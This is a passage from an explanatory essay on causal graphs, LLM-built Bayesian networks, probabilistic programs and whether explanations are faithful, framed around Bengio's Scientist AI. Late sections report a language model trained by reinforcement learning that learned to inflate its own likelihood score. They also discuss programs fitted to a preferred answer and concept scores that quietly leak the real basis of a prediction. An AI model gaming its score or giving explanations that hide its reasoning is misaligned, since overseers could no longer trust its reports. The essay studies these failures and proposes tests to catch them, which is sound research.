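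A→B and B→A belong to the same Markov equivalence class, which is the set of graphs over the same variables that imply the same conditional independencies. Alternatively, stress, which the survey didn't measure, may cause both problems, in which case P(B | do(A)) would also be 0.5. That graph has an extra variable, so it lies outside the class, and many algorithms assume that no such hidden cause exists.

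The graph for compound C has the same problem. Its arrows run from "C works" to the assertion and to the trial's result. In an equivalent graph, the arrows run from the assertion to "C works" and from there to the result. In both graphs, the assertion and the result are correlated but become independent once we know whether C works. A person would reject the second graph, but an algorithm that receives three unlabelled columns of zeros and ones has no basis for doing so.

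Some arrows can be learned from data. Suppose we could observe whether each compound works and whether its pharmacologist was paid. These two facts are independent among all compounds, but among endorsed compounds, 30 per cent of those with a paid pharmacologist work, compared with 75 per cent of the others. So both arrows point into the endorsement, because reversing either one would make payment and effectiveness correlated among all compounds. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is a collider. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly connected.

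### Keeping several graphs

In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio argues that ordinary training tends to settle on one explanation and ignore others that fit the data equally well, which can make a system confidently wrong. He proposes keeping a probability distribution over explanations. If A→B and B→A each have a probability of 0.5, then P(B | do(A)) averages 0.65 across the two graphs.

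Averaging the graphs' predictions can hide a danger. Suppose a safety rule forbids anything that would leave more than 70 per cent of the town with high blood pressure. The roadworks would be allowed under the average prediction of 65 per cent, even though one of the two graphs predicts 80 per cent. Bengio's cautious system would instead look for any plausible hypothesis that predicts serious harm, and reject the action if it found one.

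Listing every possible graph becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. There are 3 directed graphs without loops for two variables, 29,281 for five and about 4 × 10^18 for ten. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) therefore trains a GFlowNet to sample graphs in proportion to their posterior probability, scoring each graph by its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data given the graph.

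Their system, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with no arrows. At each step, a neural network gives the probability of stopping and, if the program continues, the probability of adding each arrow. The program blocks arrows that are already present or would create a loop. For the sleep survey, suppose there is so little data that A→B and B→A each score only twice as much as the graph with no arrow. A fully trained network stops immediately with probability 0.2 and adds each arrow with probability 0.4. After one arrow it has to stop, because the reverse arrow would create a loop. The three graphs therefore appear in proportion to their scores.

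DAG-GFlowNet builds each sampled graph from scratch, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one graph to a similar one and can take a long time to reach a very different graph. On small problems where the exact posterior was available, DAG-GFlowNet approximated it accurately. But Deleu and colleagues assumed that every variable had been observed, so the method doesn't directly apply to the unobserved statements that an Explainer would propose.

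More survey data would make the graph with no arrow less probable, but A→B and B→A would remain equally probable if the prior gives them equal probability. Only the prior or an intervention can distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class. Bengio suggests a prior that favours short descriptions, and notes that a theory from the scientific literature can have a very short description because the system can cite it. This would help the system consider every theory that people have already proposed, but it would also give a popular but mistaken causal direction an advantage that observational data might never remove.

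### Latent variables can be ambiguous too

Suppose half of a set of compounds work and, independently, half of their trials use a fixed diet. Let a mean that the compound works, b that its trial uses a fixed diet, and c that exactly one of a and b is true. Then a and c are also independent, each with a probability of 0.5, and together they determine b, so they can explain the trial results as well as a and b can. A network trained only to find two independent causes of the results could therefore learn a and c, and a user who took c to mean "fixed diet" would be wrong about the diet whenever the compound works.

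A representation is disentangled if each learned variable corresponds to one real factor behind the data. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unsupervised learning of such a representation is impossible without prior assumptions about both the model and the data. In their experiments, training methods produced the statistical properties they were designed to encourage, but there seemed to be no way to identify the well-disentangled models without supervision. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

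If some trial records state whether the diet was fixed, these labels can be used to check whether the network has learned c instead of b. A second set of trials with different proportions can also help. Suppose that 30 per cent of its compounds work and 90 per cent of its trials use a fixed diet. Then c is true for 10 per cent of the compounds that work and 90 per cent of those that don't, so a and c are no longer independent. Nor are b and c. Only a and b are independent in both sets, although the data still don't determine which of them is the diet. This argument assumes that the two facts affect the results in the same way in both sets.

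Assumptions about the graph can also help. Zhang and colleagues use an algorithm that detects latent variables from patterns in the correlations among measurements. It can find that several questionnaire items share an unmeasured cause, but it can't determine what that cause is. Their system, CausalBridge, infers the meaning of an unnamed variable from its position relative to a few named ones, and a language model then describes that meaning in words.

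CausalBridge can also name variables that somebody measured but never labelled. For data from a car, which involved no latent variables, it used a different algorithm to learn the graph. That algorithm placed an unnamed channel between vertical acceleration and pitch rate, and CausalBridge correctly named it longitudinal acceleration. Of two methods that ignored the graph, one named it pitch rate and the other front left wheel speed. With half the names hidden, CausalBridge did 2.2 times as well as the best competing method on the car's channels. A correct name doesn't show that the graph's arrows are correct, though. The learned graph has vertical acceleration causing longitudinal acceleration, but Zhang and colleagues themselves explain that vertical acceleration and pitch both arise when the car brakes or speeds up.

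### Building a network with a language model

Statement-variables have names from the start, so a programmer can ask a language model which of them matter and how they are related. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) does this for questions with two possible answers, such as whether to build a charging station at a particular site.

The language model first sees only the general scenario. It writes sentences about situations that would favour each answer, and then summarises them as factors with possible values. The program drops factors that make no difference, such as the colour of the vehicles. Next, the model judges 128 random combinations of values on a seven-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program converts into probabilities from 0 to 1. These judgments are coarse, so BIRD uses them only to fit one probability p for each factor value. It combines the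 values with the formula

P(answer | all factors) = Πp / (Πp + Π(1 − p)),

where Π means multiplying over the factors. Finally, the model decides which values the details of the case imply, and the program averages over the values that remain unknown.

Suppose BIRD has to predict whether the trial of compound C will succeed. The fitted probability of success is 0.7 for "the dose is high" and 0.8 for "the patients keep to a fixed diet". If both are true, the formula gives 0.56/(0.56 + 0.06), or 0.90. Adding a third true factor, "the patients avoid salty food", also with a value of 0.8, raises the answer to 0.97. The formula counts this factor as independent evidence, although it adds little to the second.

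*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found such near-duplicates in BIRD's factors. For a question about whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot or warm water, BIRD listed "Energy Efficiency" and "Energy Consumption" separately. It also found no relevant factor when the context added that the cook was at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature. Adding factors fills such gaps but creates more duplicates, so ANCHOR both enlarges the list and tries to account for the overlap.

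For everyday scenarios like the noodles, its language model writes sentences in batches of ten and extracts factors from them until it has about 80. A clustering algorithm groups factors with similar meanings, and the language model names the groups and removes repetitions. For each specific case, the program retrieves up to five factors from each of the three most relevant groups. The language model selects the factors that apply in three separate attempts, and the program keeps those with enough votes. The language model is then prompted once more to remove any that still look irrelevant.

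ANCHOR then builds two networks from the selected factors. One treats the factors as independent once the answer is known, as BIRD does. For the other, the language model proposes latent variables and assigns each factor to one of them as its parent. The language model also gives the probability of the answer given each factor, and that of each latent variable given each answer. ANCHOR sums over the latent variables exactly and takes a weighted average of the two networks' results.

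For compound C, the fixed diet and the avoidance of salty food could share the latent parent "the patients' diet was well controlled". Suppose this is true with probability 0.8 if the trial succeeds and 0.2 if it fails, and that each factor again has a value of 0.8. The prior probability of success is 0.5. If we treat the factors as independent, the two together give 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. With the latent parent, the calculation is

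(0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04) = 0.52/0.68 ≈ 0.76.

Equal weights then give a final answer of 0.85. With ten such factors, the independent network would give more than 0.99999, while the latent network could never give more than 0.80.

Some of this caution arises because ANCHOR, as a shortcut, uses the language model's estimate of the probability of success given one factor, 0.8, as the probability of the factor given its latent parent. With a single factor, the latent network therefore gives success a probability of 0.68, which contradicts the language model's estimate of 0.8.

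### How well do these networks predict?

Feng and colleagues report that BIRD's probabilities agreed with human judgments on 30 per cent more cases than probabilities that language models gave directly. Qiu and colleagues tested both systems on an extended version of Common2Sense, one of Feng and colleagues' datasets. Each test presents two conditions that support the same answer, and the system must decide which supports it more strongly, or whether both support it equally. The table gives overall F1, a measure of agreement with people that runs from 0 to 1, for the language model Qwen2.5-72B. Random guessing scores 0.333.

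| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Probability stated after written reasoning | 0.311 |
| BIRD, original version | 0.421 |
| Probability of the answer token | 0.447 |
| Probability stated directly | 0.470 |
| BIRD, made to use at least one factor | 0.526 |
| Both conditions compared in one prompt | 0.534 |
| ANCHOR | 0.606 |

The original BIRD found no relevant factor in about 12 per cent of cases. Feng and colleagues had removed such cases by hand, but Qiu and colleagues kept them, which helps to explain BIRD's low score. Even the adjusted version beat direct answers by only 12 per cent in relative terms. These results come from a competitor. Qwen2.5-72B is also an old model, and the advantage over direct answers might be smaller with current ones.

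The latent variables seem to help some models more than others. Removing the latent network reduced ANCHOR's score from 0.596 to 0.506 with Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 0.572 to 0.558 with the smaller Qwen2.5-32B. On Today, a dataset about the order of events, ANCHOR was right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for BIRD. It also scored higher than the other methods using the same model on four fact-checking datasets, but each dataset had only 100 examples, and its lead over the next best method was at most about 2 points.

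Qiu and colleagues describe ANCHOR's probabilities as well calibrated, but their main test checks only whether the probabilities are in the right order. A system that gave 0.98 and 0.99 where 0.55 and 0.60 were correct would pass. They acknowledge that their data are poorly suited to measuring calibration.

Their tests also can't show whether the arrows are causal, because ANCHOR never has to predict the effect of an intervention. The paper's main text draws arrows from the answer to the latent variables, while its pseudocode draws them from the latent variables to the answer. In the diet example, both versions give the same probability of success for any combination of factors. The two graphs are equivalent, and the numbers are the same as in the sleep survey. But if an intervention controlled the patients' diet, the probability of success would stay at 0.5 with the main text's arrows and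 rise to 0.8 with the pseudocode's.

The latent variables' names can also mislead readers about which factors the network has combined. In the noodle example, the latent variable for safety contains four factors about water temperature, while "food safety" is under flavour and "reduced cooking time" is under texture. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless call the grouping logically coherent.

### Combining language models with data

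Early tests suggested that language models were poor at causal reasoning. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes a test in which seventeen models had to infer causal relations from statements about correlations. They performed close to random. Further training helped, but the improvement didn't carry over to unfamiliar kinds of question.

That test deliberately excluded knowledge of the world, which a language model might add to the data. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) used such knowledge to orient arrows that statistics leave undecided. The study generated artificial data from 26 published networks with 8 to 70 variables, on subjects from crop disease to shipping accidents. Three algorithms learned graphs from samples of 10,000 records. Separately, three inexpensive language models each proposed three graphs for each of two kinds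 of prompt, giving 18 graphs per network.

For every pair of variables, the method records the support for an arrow in each direction, for a connection of unknown direction, and for no connection. It then averages the support from the algorithms and the language models with equal weight. Suppose the algorithms give 0.3 to A→B, 0.3 to B→A and 0.4 to a connection of unknown direction, while the language models give 0.8 to A→B, 0.1 to B→A and 0.1 to no connection. The average is 0.55 for A→B and 0.20 for B→A, so the final graph has an arrow from A to B. A program adds arrows in order of support and skips any that would create a loop. Kitson and Constantinou warn that the support values are not calibrated posterior probabilities.

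The combined graphs had a mean F1 of 0.760, compared with 0.662 for algorithms using data alone and 0.572 for language models alone. F1 balances finding the true arrows against adding false ones. The combined graphs scored higher than both sources on 22 of the 26 networks. The algorithms found 80 per cent of the true connections and the language models found 60 per cent. However, the language models got the direction right for 96 per cent of the connections they found, compared with 77 per cent for the algorithms.

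The language models often confused direct with indirect causes. Of the false arrows they proposed, 31 per cent joined variables connected through an intermediate cause, and 30 per cent joined variables with a common cause. Only 7 per cent reversed a true arrow.

When Kitson and Constantinou compared equivalence classes instead of individual arrows, the combined graphs were on average no closer to the correct graphs than those from the better single source. The language models mainly supplied arrow directions, including some that observational data could not have confirmed.

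They could also have remembered the published networks. To make this harder, Kitson and Constantinou renamed the variables and the subject of each network. For example, in the well-known Asia network, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel". But the language model that chose the new names and wrote the descriptions had access to the correct graph, so its wording might have contained hints.

They later asked another language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how recognisable each network was. When it was given only the names, renaming reduced the rating of a crop-disease network from 7 to 2, but a network for monitoring hospital patients was still rated 9. The ratings barely correlated with the benefit of combining the sources. This is weak evidence against memorisation, because a remembered graph would also raise the language models' own score, which is part of the baseline. The language models'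 separate scores are stronger evidence. Alone, they scored only about 0.40 on a protein network and 0.41 on a weather network, both rated 9, but over 0.80 on property investment and football networks, both rated 2.

Even without memorisation, the 96 per cent figure shows only that the language models reproduce expert opinion about direction well. The 26 reference graphs came from experts or literature reviews, and the models learned from similar literature. The artificial data were generated from the experts' graphs, so they would repeat any mistakes the experts made.

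### What an elicited arrow establishes

An elicited graph records what a language model outputs about the world. An arrow from bad sleep to high blood pressure might be correct, but confirming it requires an intervention, such as changing people's sleep and measuring their blood pressure.

The arrow also doesn't describe how the language model works. ANCHOR's final answer follows from its graph, so we can calculate how much the answer changes when a factor's value changes from 0.8 to 0.6. But the 0.8 comes from a separate call to the language model, and the graph doesn't show how the network produced it, so finding out requires experiments on the network itself.

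The Scientist AI's rules for records suggest treating such an arrow as a communication act, like the pharmacologist's claim, so the Predictor still has to estimate how likely it is to be true. The Predictor should also account for copying, because 18 answers from three models trained on much the same literature are far from 18 independent sources.

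## What does writing an explanation as code add?

An arrow from "C works" to the trial's result shows that the first affects the second, but not by how much. In the structural causal model for compound C, an equation specified the size of the effect. A programmer can write such an equation as a function that takes the values of a variable's causes and some randomness, and returns the variable's value. A computer can then run the whole explanation, so nobody has to judge by eye whether the answer follows from it.

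### A causal model as a program

The Scientist AI has too many statement-variables to list an equation for each. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a causal model as a program that takes any variable and returns its equation. For example, a single rule could cover the trials of every compound. They also require future events to follow the same mechanisms as past ones. This is easy in code, because next year's trial can use the same function as last year's.

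Bengio and colleagues define a causal model as also being a true-or-false variable, which can equal 1 only if all the model's equations hold. The system can therefore give a whole theory a probability, just as it does for "C works". The probabilities of different theories need not sum to 1, because two programs can both be true, as when one contains the number 0.7 where the other has 7/10. It can be difficult to recognise that two longer programs are equivalent, so Bengio and colleagues expect the system to learn to do this.

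Their prior favours short programs exponentially, and in the simplest version each extra bit halves a program's prior probability. Suppose that in a short program every source endorses 80 per cent of the compounds that work and 20 per cent of the rest, and that a longer program adds an exception for paid sources, who endorse everything. If the exception takes 30 bits, the longer program starts out about a billion times less probable. But each time a paid source endorses a compound known not to work, the longer program gives that record a probability of 1 instead of 0.2. Thirteen such endorsements favour the longer program by a factor of 5^13, or about 1.2 billion, so it overtakes the short one if the two agree about everything else. An exception that explained only one or two odd cases would not gain enough to offset its lower prior.

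However, the length of a program depends on the language. If the language already had a short word for "paid source", the exception might take only 10 bits, and five endorsements would be enough. Length also doesn't determine the direction of every arrow. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the same mass in kilograms and in pounds. One program calculates the pounds from the kilograms, another does the reverse, and no data can distinguish them. Timestamps help in other cases, since a cause can't come later than its effect.

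### Compound C as a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program is ordinary code that can also make random choices and condition on evidence. Here is the example of compound C in WebPPL, a small probabilistic language based on JavaScript:

```
var model = function() {
  var works    = flip(0.3)
  var endorsed = flip(works ? 0.8 : 0.2)
  var success  = flip(works ? 0.7 : 0.1)
  condition(endorsed)
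  return success
}
Infer({model: model, method: 'rejection', samples: 1000})
```

The instruction flip(0.3) gives "true" with probability 0.3, and "works ? 0.8 : 0.2" means 0.8 if C works and 0.2 otherwise. The last line passes the model to an inference engine, which is software that can run any program in the language. With the rejection method, the engine runs the model repeatedly and discards every run in which the source didn't endorse C. About 380 of every 1,000 runs remain, and the trial succeeds in about 182 of them, which gives the same 0.48 as before.

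The code shows that there is no arrow from the assertion to the trial, because the line for "success" doesn't use "endorsed". A reader can also change an assumption and run the program again without using the network that wrote it. Returning "works" instead of "success" gives 0.63. Lowering the prior from 0.3 to 0.05 reduces the trial's chance of success to 0.20. Replacing the second flip with the constant "true" represents an intervention in which the manufacturer pays for the endorsement, and it reduces the chance of success to 0.28.

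### Letting a language model write the program

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong et al., 2023) proposes that a language model should translate ordinary sentences into probabilistic programs and leave the inference to an engine. It deals with texts that state all the relevant structure. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins et al., 2025) extends the idea to texts that leave some of it unstated, using a system called a model synthesis architecture.

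The system reads a short account of a sports tournament and some questions about it. The language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first translates the results and questions into code, using functions it has not yet defined, such as "beat" or "pulled_muscle_in_match". It then writes the missing background knowledge in English, for instance that stronger athletes tend to try harder, and lists which variables depend on which. It produces eight versions of this background and scores them using a separate prompt. The model then writes a full program from the highest-scoring version, defining all the functions, and WebPPL's engine runs it.

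In one account, Kay pulls a shoulder muscle during the first match of a tug-of-war. The language model's program includes two numbers that aren't in the account: every athlete has a 0.05 chance of such an injury in each match, and an injured athlete loses 30 per cent of their pulling strength.

Wong and colleagues compared the programs' answers with people's in three experiments, with 78, 80 and 20 participants. People estimated how strong the athletes were and how hard they had tried (or, in the biathlon, how accurately they had shot), and predicted the results of new matches. Participants were given a detailed explanation of each sport's rules in the first experiment, and only the names of the important variables in the second. The third added remarks by other participants about details such as injuries or energy drinks, which no ready-made model of the sport would have covered.

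The programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one half of the participants' answers matched the other half's. They also tended to be closer to people's answers than those the same language model gave directly or after written reasoning. The difference was largest in the third experiment, while in the biathlon all the methods did about equally well. Wong and colleagues noticed that the language model sometimes reversed its assessment of a strong athlete after a single surprising defeat. The programs weighed the defeat against all the other matches, much as people did.

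Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) quantify a similar comparison in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The table gives R², the squared correlation between a system's average answers and people's, which is 1 if the two sets of answers fall on a straight line when plotted against each other.

| Source of the answers | R² with people |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, answering directly | 0.509 |
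| Wong and colleagues' programs | 0.769 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on programs' answers | 0.775 |

A model with 70 billion parameters wrote the programs, while one with 8 billion gave the direct answers, so part of the gap may be due to size. Newer models don't necessarily close the gap. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) collected at least 25 human judgments on each of 210 inferences and found that current reasoning models did not reproduce the distribution of people's answers, though it didn't test programs. All these figures measure agreement with people, not accuracy. The tournaments were invented, so nobody could check the predictions against real results.

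### Using programs only for training

The last row of the table comes from a different use of programs. Zhang and colleagues had a language model invent 14,912 scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects, and write a program for each. They used an inference engine to calculate the posteriors for 59,633 questions, then trained a small network to output those posteriors directly. This is amortised inference, as in the simulated cases of compound C, but with a new program for every scenario.

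The training also helped on unrelated tasks. On a benchmark of numerical estimates, the average error of Llama 3 8B fell from 29.0 to 23.3. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, its accuracy rose only from 60.0 to 61.2 per cent, but its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.281 to 0.112. Rescaling the original model's confidence by a single factor, which takes much less computation, reduced the calibration error to 0.100. Doing both reduced it to 0.069, so training on the programs improved calibration beyond what rescaling achieved alone.

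Once trained, though, the network answers in a single pass without a program, so the user gets a number with no explanation. Zhang and colleagues also treat the programs' posteriors as the truth when they measure errors on their own scenarios. On that test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama. That may be a real weakness, but the test would also penalise a model for correctly disagreeing with a bad program. Zhang and colleagues accept that their method depends on whether the programs capture the scenarios, and they checked only some of the programs.

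### Programs for problems with definite answers

Faithful Chain-of-Thought (Lyu et al., 2023) divides the work in the same way for problems without uncertainty. A language model translates the question into a formal language, such as Python for calculations or PDDL for planning, and a second stage solves the formal version (*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, 2024).

Suppose a trial starts with 240 patients, a third of them drop out, and half of the rest respond to the drug. A correct translation is 240 × (1 − 1/3) × 1/2, and Python returns 80. If the language model instead takes half of all 240 patients, it writes 240 × 1/2, and Python still does the arithmetic correctly but returns 120.

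*Logic-LM* (2023), which uses logic solvers in the same way, states that the reasoning is faithful as long as the problem is formulated correctly. Later systems still depend on this condition. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) translates problems into constraints for a solver and includes a way to relax them, partly because the translations may contain errors. Another remedy is to translate the problem several times and take a majority vote over the answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes this approach but still lists small translation errors and lost information among the basic weaknesses of solver-based methods.

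Voting corrects random errors but not a misreading that every translation shares. *HyperLogic* (2026) is a set of Chinese logic problems whose official answers come from running code. Its developers used independent translations by two models, several rounds of auditing and human expert review, but still could not rule out shared misinterpretations.

### What running the program guarantees

If the engine works correctly, the answer follows from the program. The answers from one program are coherent, apart from sampling error, so they would leave no residual in Potash's test. The language model that wrote the program could still be incoherent. If asked the same question twice, it might write one program that gives 0.48 and another that gives 0.60.

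In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the program is a faithful explanation of the step from program to answer, because changing the program changes the answer in a way that anyone can check. The name "Faithful Chain-of-Thought" is accurate for this step, but it doesn't cover the step from the question to the program, where the language model chooses the variables, numbers and structure.

A program can run without matching its English description. Wong and colleagues found cases in which the description made a canoe race depend on each team's average speed, but the program didn't calculate an average. Many programs also failed to carry an injury forward into later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after". Their system kept the first program that ran and returned answers, so it could keep a program with either mistake.

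Choosing programs by how well they fit the data can also reward programs that inflate their scores. The usual score is the probability that a program gives to what happened. The program for compound C gives 0.38 to an endorsement and 0.62 to no endorsement, and these sum to 1. But many probabilistic languages have an instruction that raises the score by an arbitrary amount. Doubling the score would produce "probabilities" of 0.76 and 1.24. The program would seem to explain an endorsement twice as well, but the probability it gives that C works would still be 0.63.

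Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, observed this in training. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to write programs that explained three true-or-false observations, and rewarded it for the score. In both training runs, the model began to inflate the score within the first few steps. Its instructions listed the commands that make this possible as allowed, which probably made the trick easier to find. Other tricks include counting the same observation twice, which would raise the probability that compound C works from 0.63 to 0.87, as if a second, independent pharmacologist had endorsed it.

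Karwowski and colleagues proved that programs in a suitably restricted language can't inflate their scores in this way. Their checker for PyMC, a widely used probabilistic language, rejected all 20 examples of score inflation they had collected and accepted a program with none. They present the result as a warning for automated scientists, and mention the Scientist AI as one proposal for building them. The Scientist AI's training target is the posterior, not a score that a program computes for itself, but any implementation that searched for programs by likelihood would need such a check.

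The check shows only that the probabilities add up. The program would still pass if someone changed the prior for compound C from 0.30 to 0.56.

### Was the program fitted to the answer?

If the prior is 0.56 and everything else is unchanged, the program gives the trial a 0.60 chance of success, which was the Predictor's direct answer in the earlier example. A network whose direct answer was already 0.60 could write the program with this prior, and the result would look like independent support for that answer. A reader who didn't know how often compounds of this kind work would have no reason to find 0.56 less plausible than 0.30.

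Language models can write programs to fit answers fixed in advance. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) gave a model puzzles about coloured grids, each with a wrong answer that a person had produced, and asked for a program that a person making that mistake might have followed. The 93,855 attempts on 723 puzzles produced 8,246 different valid programs that explained human errors. A working program can therefore accompany a wrong answer. But the study requested these programs deliberately, to study mistakes, so it does not show that language models fit programs to their own preferences when nobody asks them to.

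Wong and colleagues report that the example programs in the prompt often influenced the new programs too much, and that the new programs were less varied than they should have been. This is some evidence that a program's numbers and structure can depend on text other than the facts of the case. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report testing whether they also depend on a preferred answer.

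For such a test, an experimenter could request many programs about compound C and add a hint to a random half of the prompts that the user expects the trial to succeed. The user's expectation is not evidence about the drug. If the average prior were 0.56 with the hint and 0.30 without it, the hint would have changed the programs by suggesting an answer, even though every program would still run correctly.

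A second test would hide the evidence while the language model writes the program. In Wong and colleagues' system, the model is given the match results and the questions from the start, so it could choose background assumptions that suit a particular conclusion. For compound C, the experimenter could disclose that a pharmacologist has published an opinion, but reveal that it is an endorsement only after the model has written the program. The experimenter should still disclose the subject of the question, because the model needs it to work out which variables are relevant.

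The third test doesn't require adding a hint or hiding anything. The experimenter asks for one set of programs in which the pharmacologist endorses C and another in which the pharmacologist reports that it doesn't work. The prior describes what was known before the report, so its average should be the same in both sets. If the average were 0.56 after an endorsement and 0.15 after a denial, the model would have used the report to choose the prior, and conditioning on the report would then count it twice.

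## Does making the answer depend on named variables make the explanation faithful?

The Scientist AI's probabilities all come from a neural network, so its answer doesn't depend on its explanation as plainly as a program's answer depends on the program. Bengio and colleagues argue that the training objective and the way these probabilities combine tie the explanation to the answer.

### Why a decorative explanation should be costly

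Bengio and colleagues begin their argument with the averaged answer, which for the trial of compound C was 0.63 × 0.7 + 0.37 × 0.1 ≈ 0.48. If the probability that C lowers blood pressure were 0.17 instead of 0.63, the answer would be 0.20. The statement "C lowers blood pressure" therefore contributes to the answer, unlike a paragraph that a chatbot writes after answering.

Training should strengthen the link between the stated reasons and the prediction. When a prediction is an average, training adjusts every probability used to compute it. If the trial of C fails, training lowers both the probability that C works and the probability of success given that C works. The stated reasons therefore have to help the network predict.

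The training objective also penalises any gap between the direct and averaged answers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion must break the rules of probability somewhere. They apply the same reasoning to safety checks, where the objective would penalise the network for passing a harmful action because each step of the argument for it looked reasonable.

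### A coherent explanation that does no work

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose the Predictor still gives C a 0.63 chance of working, but gives the trial a 0.48 chance of success whether C works or not. Then

0.63 × 0.48 + 0.37 × 0.48 = 0.48.

The direct and averaged answers agree, but if we replace 0.63 with 0.05 or 0.99, the answer is still 0.48. The statement appears in the trace but doesn't affect the result, so a coherent explanation isn't necessarily faithful.

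Checking more of the Predictor's probabilities might reveal the problem. After a successful trial, the correct probability that C works is 0.92. If the Predictor gave that figure, its probabilities would be inconsistent, because a result that is equally likely whether or not C works is no evidence about C. But if it kept the probability at 0.63 after a success, its probabilities would be consistent again, with the drug's effect and the trial's result independent.

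Such a Predictor is inaccurate, and trials of endorsed compounds would show this if later research had established whether each compound works. With a logarithmic penalty, a Predictor that always answers 0.48 has an average penalty of 0.69, while one that answers 0.7 for the compounds that work and 0.1 for the others averages 0.51. Training on these records would move the first Predictor's answers towards the second's.

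The formal objective covers this case. Bengio and colleagues require it to reach zero only if every answer in a large family of queries equals the Bayesian posterior, and "will the trial succeed, given that C works?" would be one of those queries. A perfectly trained Predictor would therefore answer 0.7 if the posterior is 0.7. The protection comes from the accuracy of the answers, so it depends on the quality of the evidence behind the posterior and on how closely the network approximates that posterior.

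The necessary data are missing when nobody finds out independently whether the latent statement was true. More trials alone wouldn't help. If each compound had two trials, the correct chance of success in the second would be 0.65 after a success in the first and 0.32 after a failure. A Predictor could learn to give these numbers directly from the first result and still ignore whether C works. To fit the data, it would have to connect the two trials, but not through the statement in the explanation.

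Bengio and colleagues class people's intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the system can only ever infer them. They also require the dataset to become fully informative as it grows, which means that it must eventually reveal everything about the causal model that observable variables could reveal. This condition applies only in the limit, so a finite dataset may still contain too few cases to show how a particular hidden motive affects a particular outcome. An operator may need to know that effect before approving an action.

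In the simplest case, a reader can detect that an explanation doesn't affect the answer by comparing the probability of success when the latent statement is true with the probability when it is false. If both are 0.48, the statement has no effect. If they are 0.7 and 0.1, the averaged answer depends on the 0.63 probability that the statement is true. But this comparison doesn't show whether the variable called "C lowers blood pressure" contains only the information its name suggests.

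### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied this question in a simpler design, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-named concepts from its input and then computes its answer from them. Given a photograph x of a bird, one network, g, produces scores for concepts such as "has a red wing", and a second network, f, predicts the species from those scores. The answer is f(g(x)), so f never receives the photograph itself.

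Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They tested it on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee x-rays, with clinical signs as the concepts for grading the severity of osteoarthritis. The models predicted the concepts well and answered about as accurately as ordinary networks. The two parts can learn separately, with f training on the correct concepts, or jointly, with one penalty for wrong concepts and another for wrong answers.

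Concepts can be hard or soft. A hard concept is 0 or 1, so a bird either has a red wing or doesn't. A soft concept is a score such as 0.64, which the second network receives unchanged. Soft concepts preserve the first network's uncertainty and make joint training easier, because a small change in a score produces a small change in the answer.

Both kinds are attractive mainly because a person can correct them. If the model misses a red wing, a birdwatcher can change that concept and the second network will recompute the species. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The experimenter sets a hard concept to its true value. A soft score may never have reached 0 or 1 in training, so the experimenter replaces it with the 5th percentile of that concept's scores if the concept is absent and the 95th if it is present.

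This design solves the problem of the chatbot's added paragraph, because the model has to compute its answer from the concept scores. But it doesn't guarantee that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

### How a concept score can carry the answer

Suppose a concept bottleneck model predicts the results of drug trials from a single soft concept, "the compound works". Two hospitals each run half the trials. The blood-pressure monitors at the first hospital always show a fall, and those at the second never do, so the hospital alone determines the result. At both hospitals, 63 per cent of the compounds work.

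The best score for the concept would be 0.63 in every case, and the second network could then do no better than a coin flip. But the first network's input identifies the hospital running the trial. If the first network outputs 0.64 for the first hospital and 0.61 for the second, the second network can predict success whenever the score is above 0.625 and always be right.

This trick raises the average penalty on the concept by only about 0.0005, or less than 0.1 per cent, while the penalty on the answer can fall from 0.69 to nearly zero. Someone who reads the explanation will see that the compound probably works, with a score of about 0.6 for successes and failures alike, and will find no mention of hospitals.

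Researchers call it leakage when information about the answer passes through a named variable without being part of its stated meaning. Correcting the concept exposes the problem. If a pharmacologist replaces every score with the correct value for "works" or "doesn't work", the second network will predict success for exactly the compounds that work. Its accuracy then falls from 100 to 50 per cent, because the monitors ignore the drug's effect.

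Hard concepts would prevent this leakage, because 0.61 and 0.64 both round to 1. They would also reduce the accuracy to 50 per cent, which shows that the single concept doesn't contain enough information to predict the result. Rounding doesn't prevent all leakage, since a model with many hard concepts can set an unimportant one to 1 or 0 to pass on other information.

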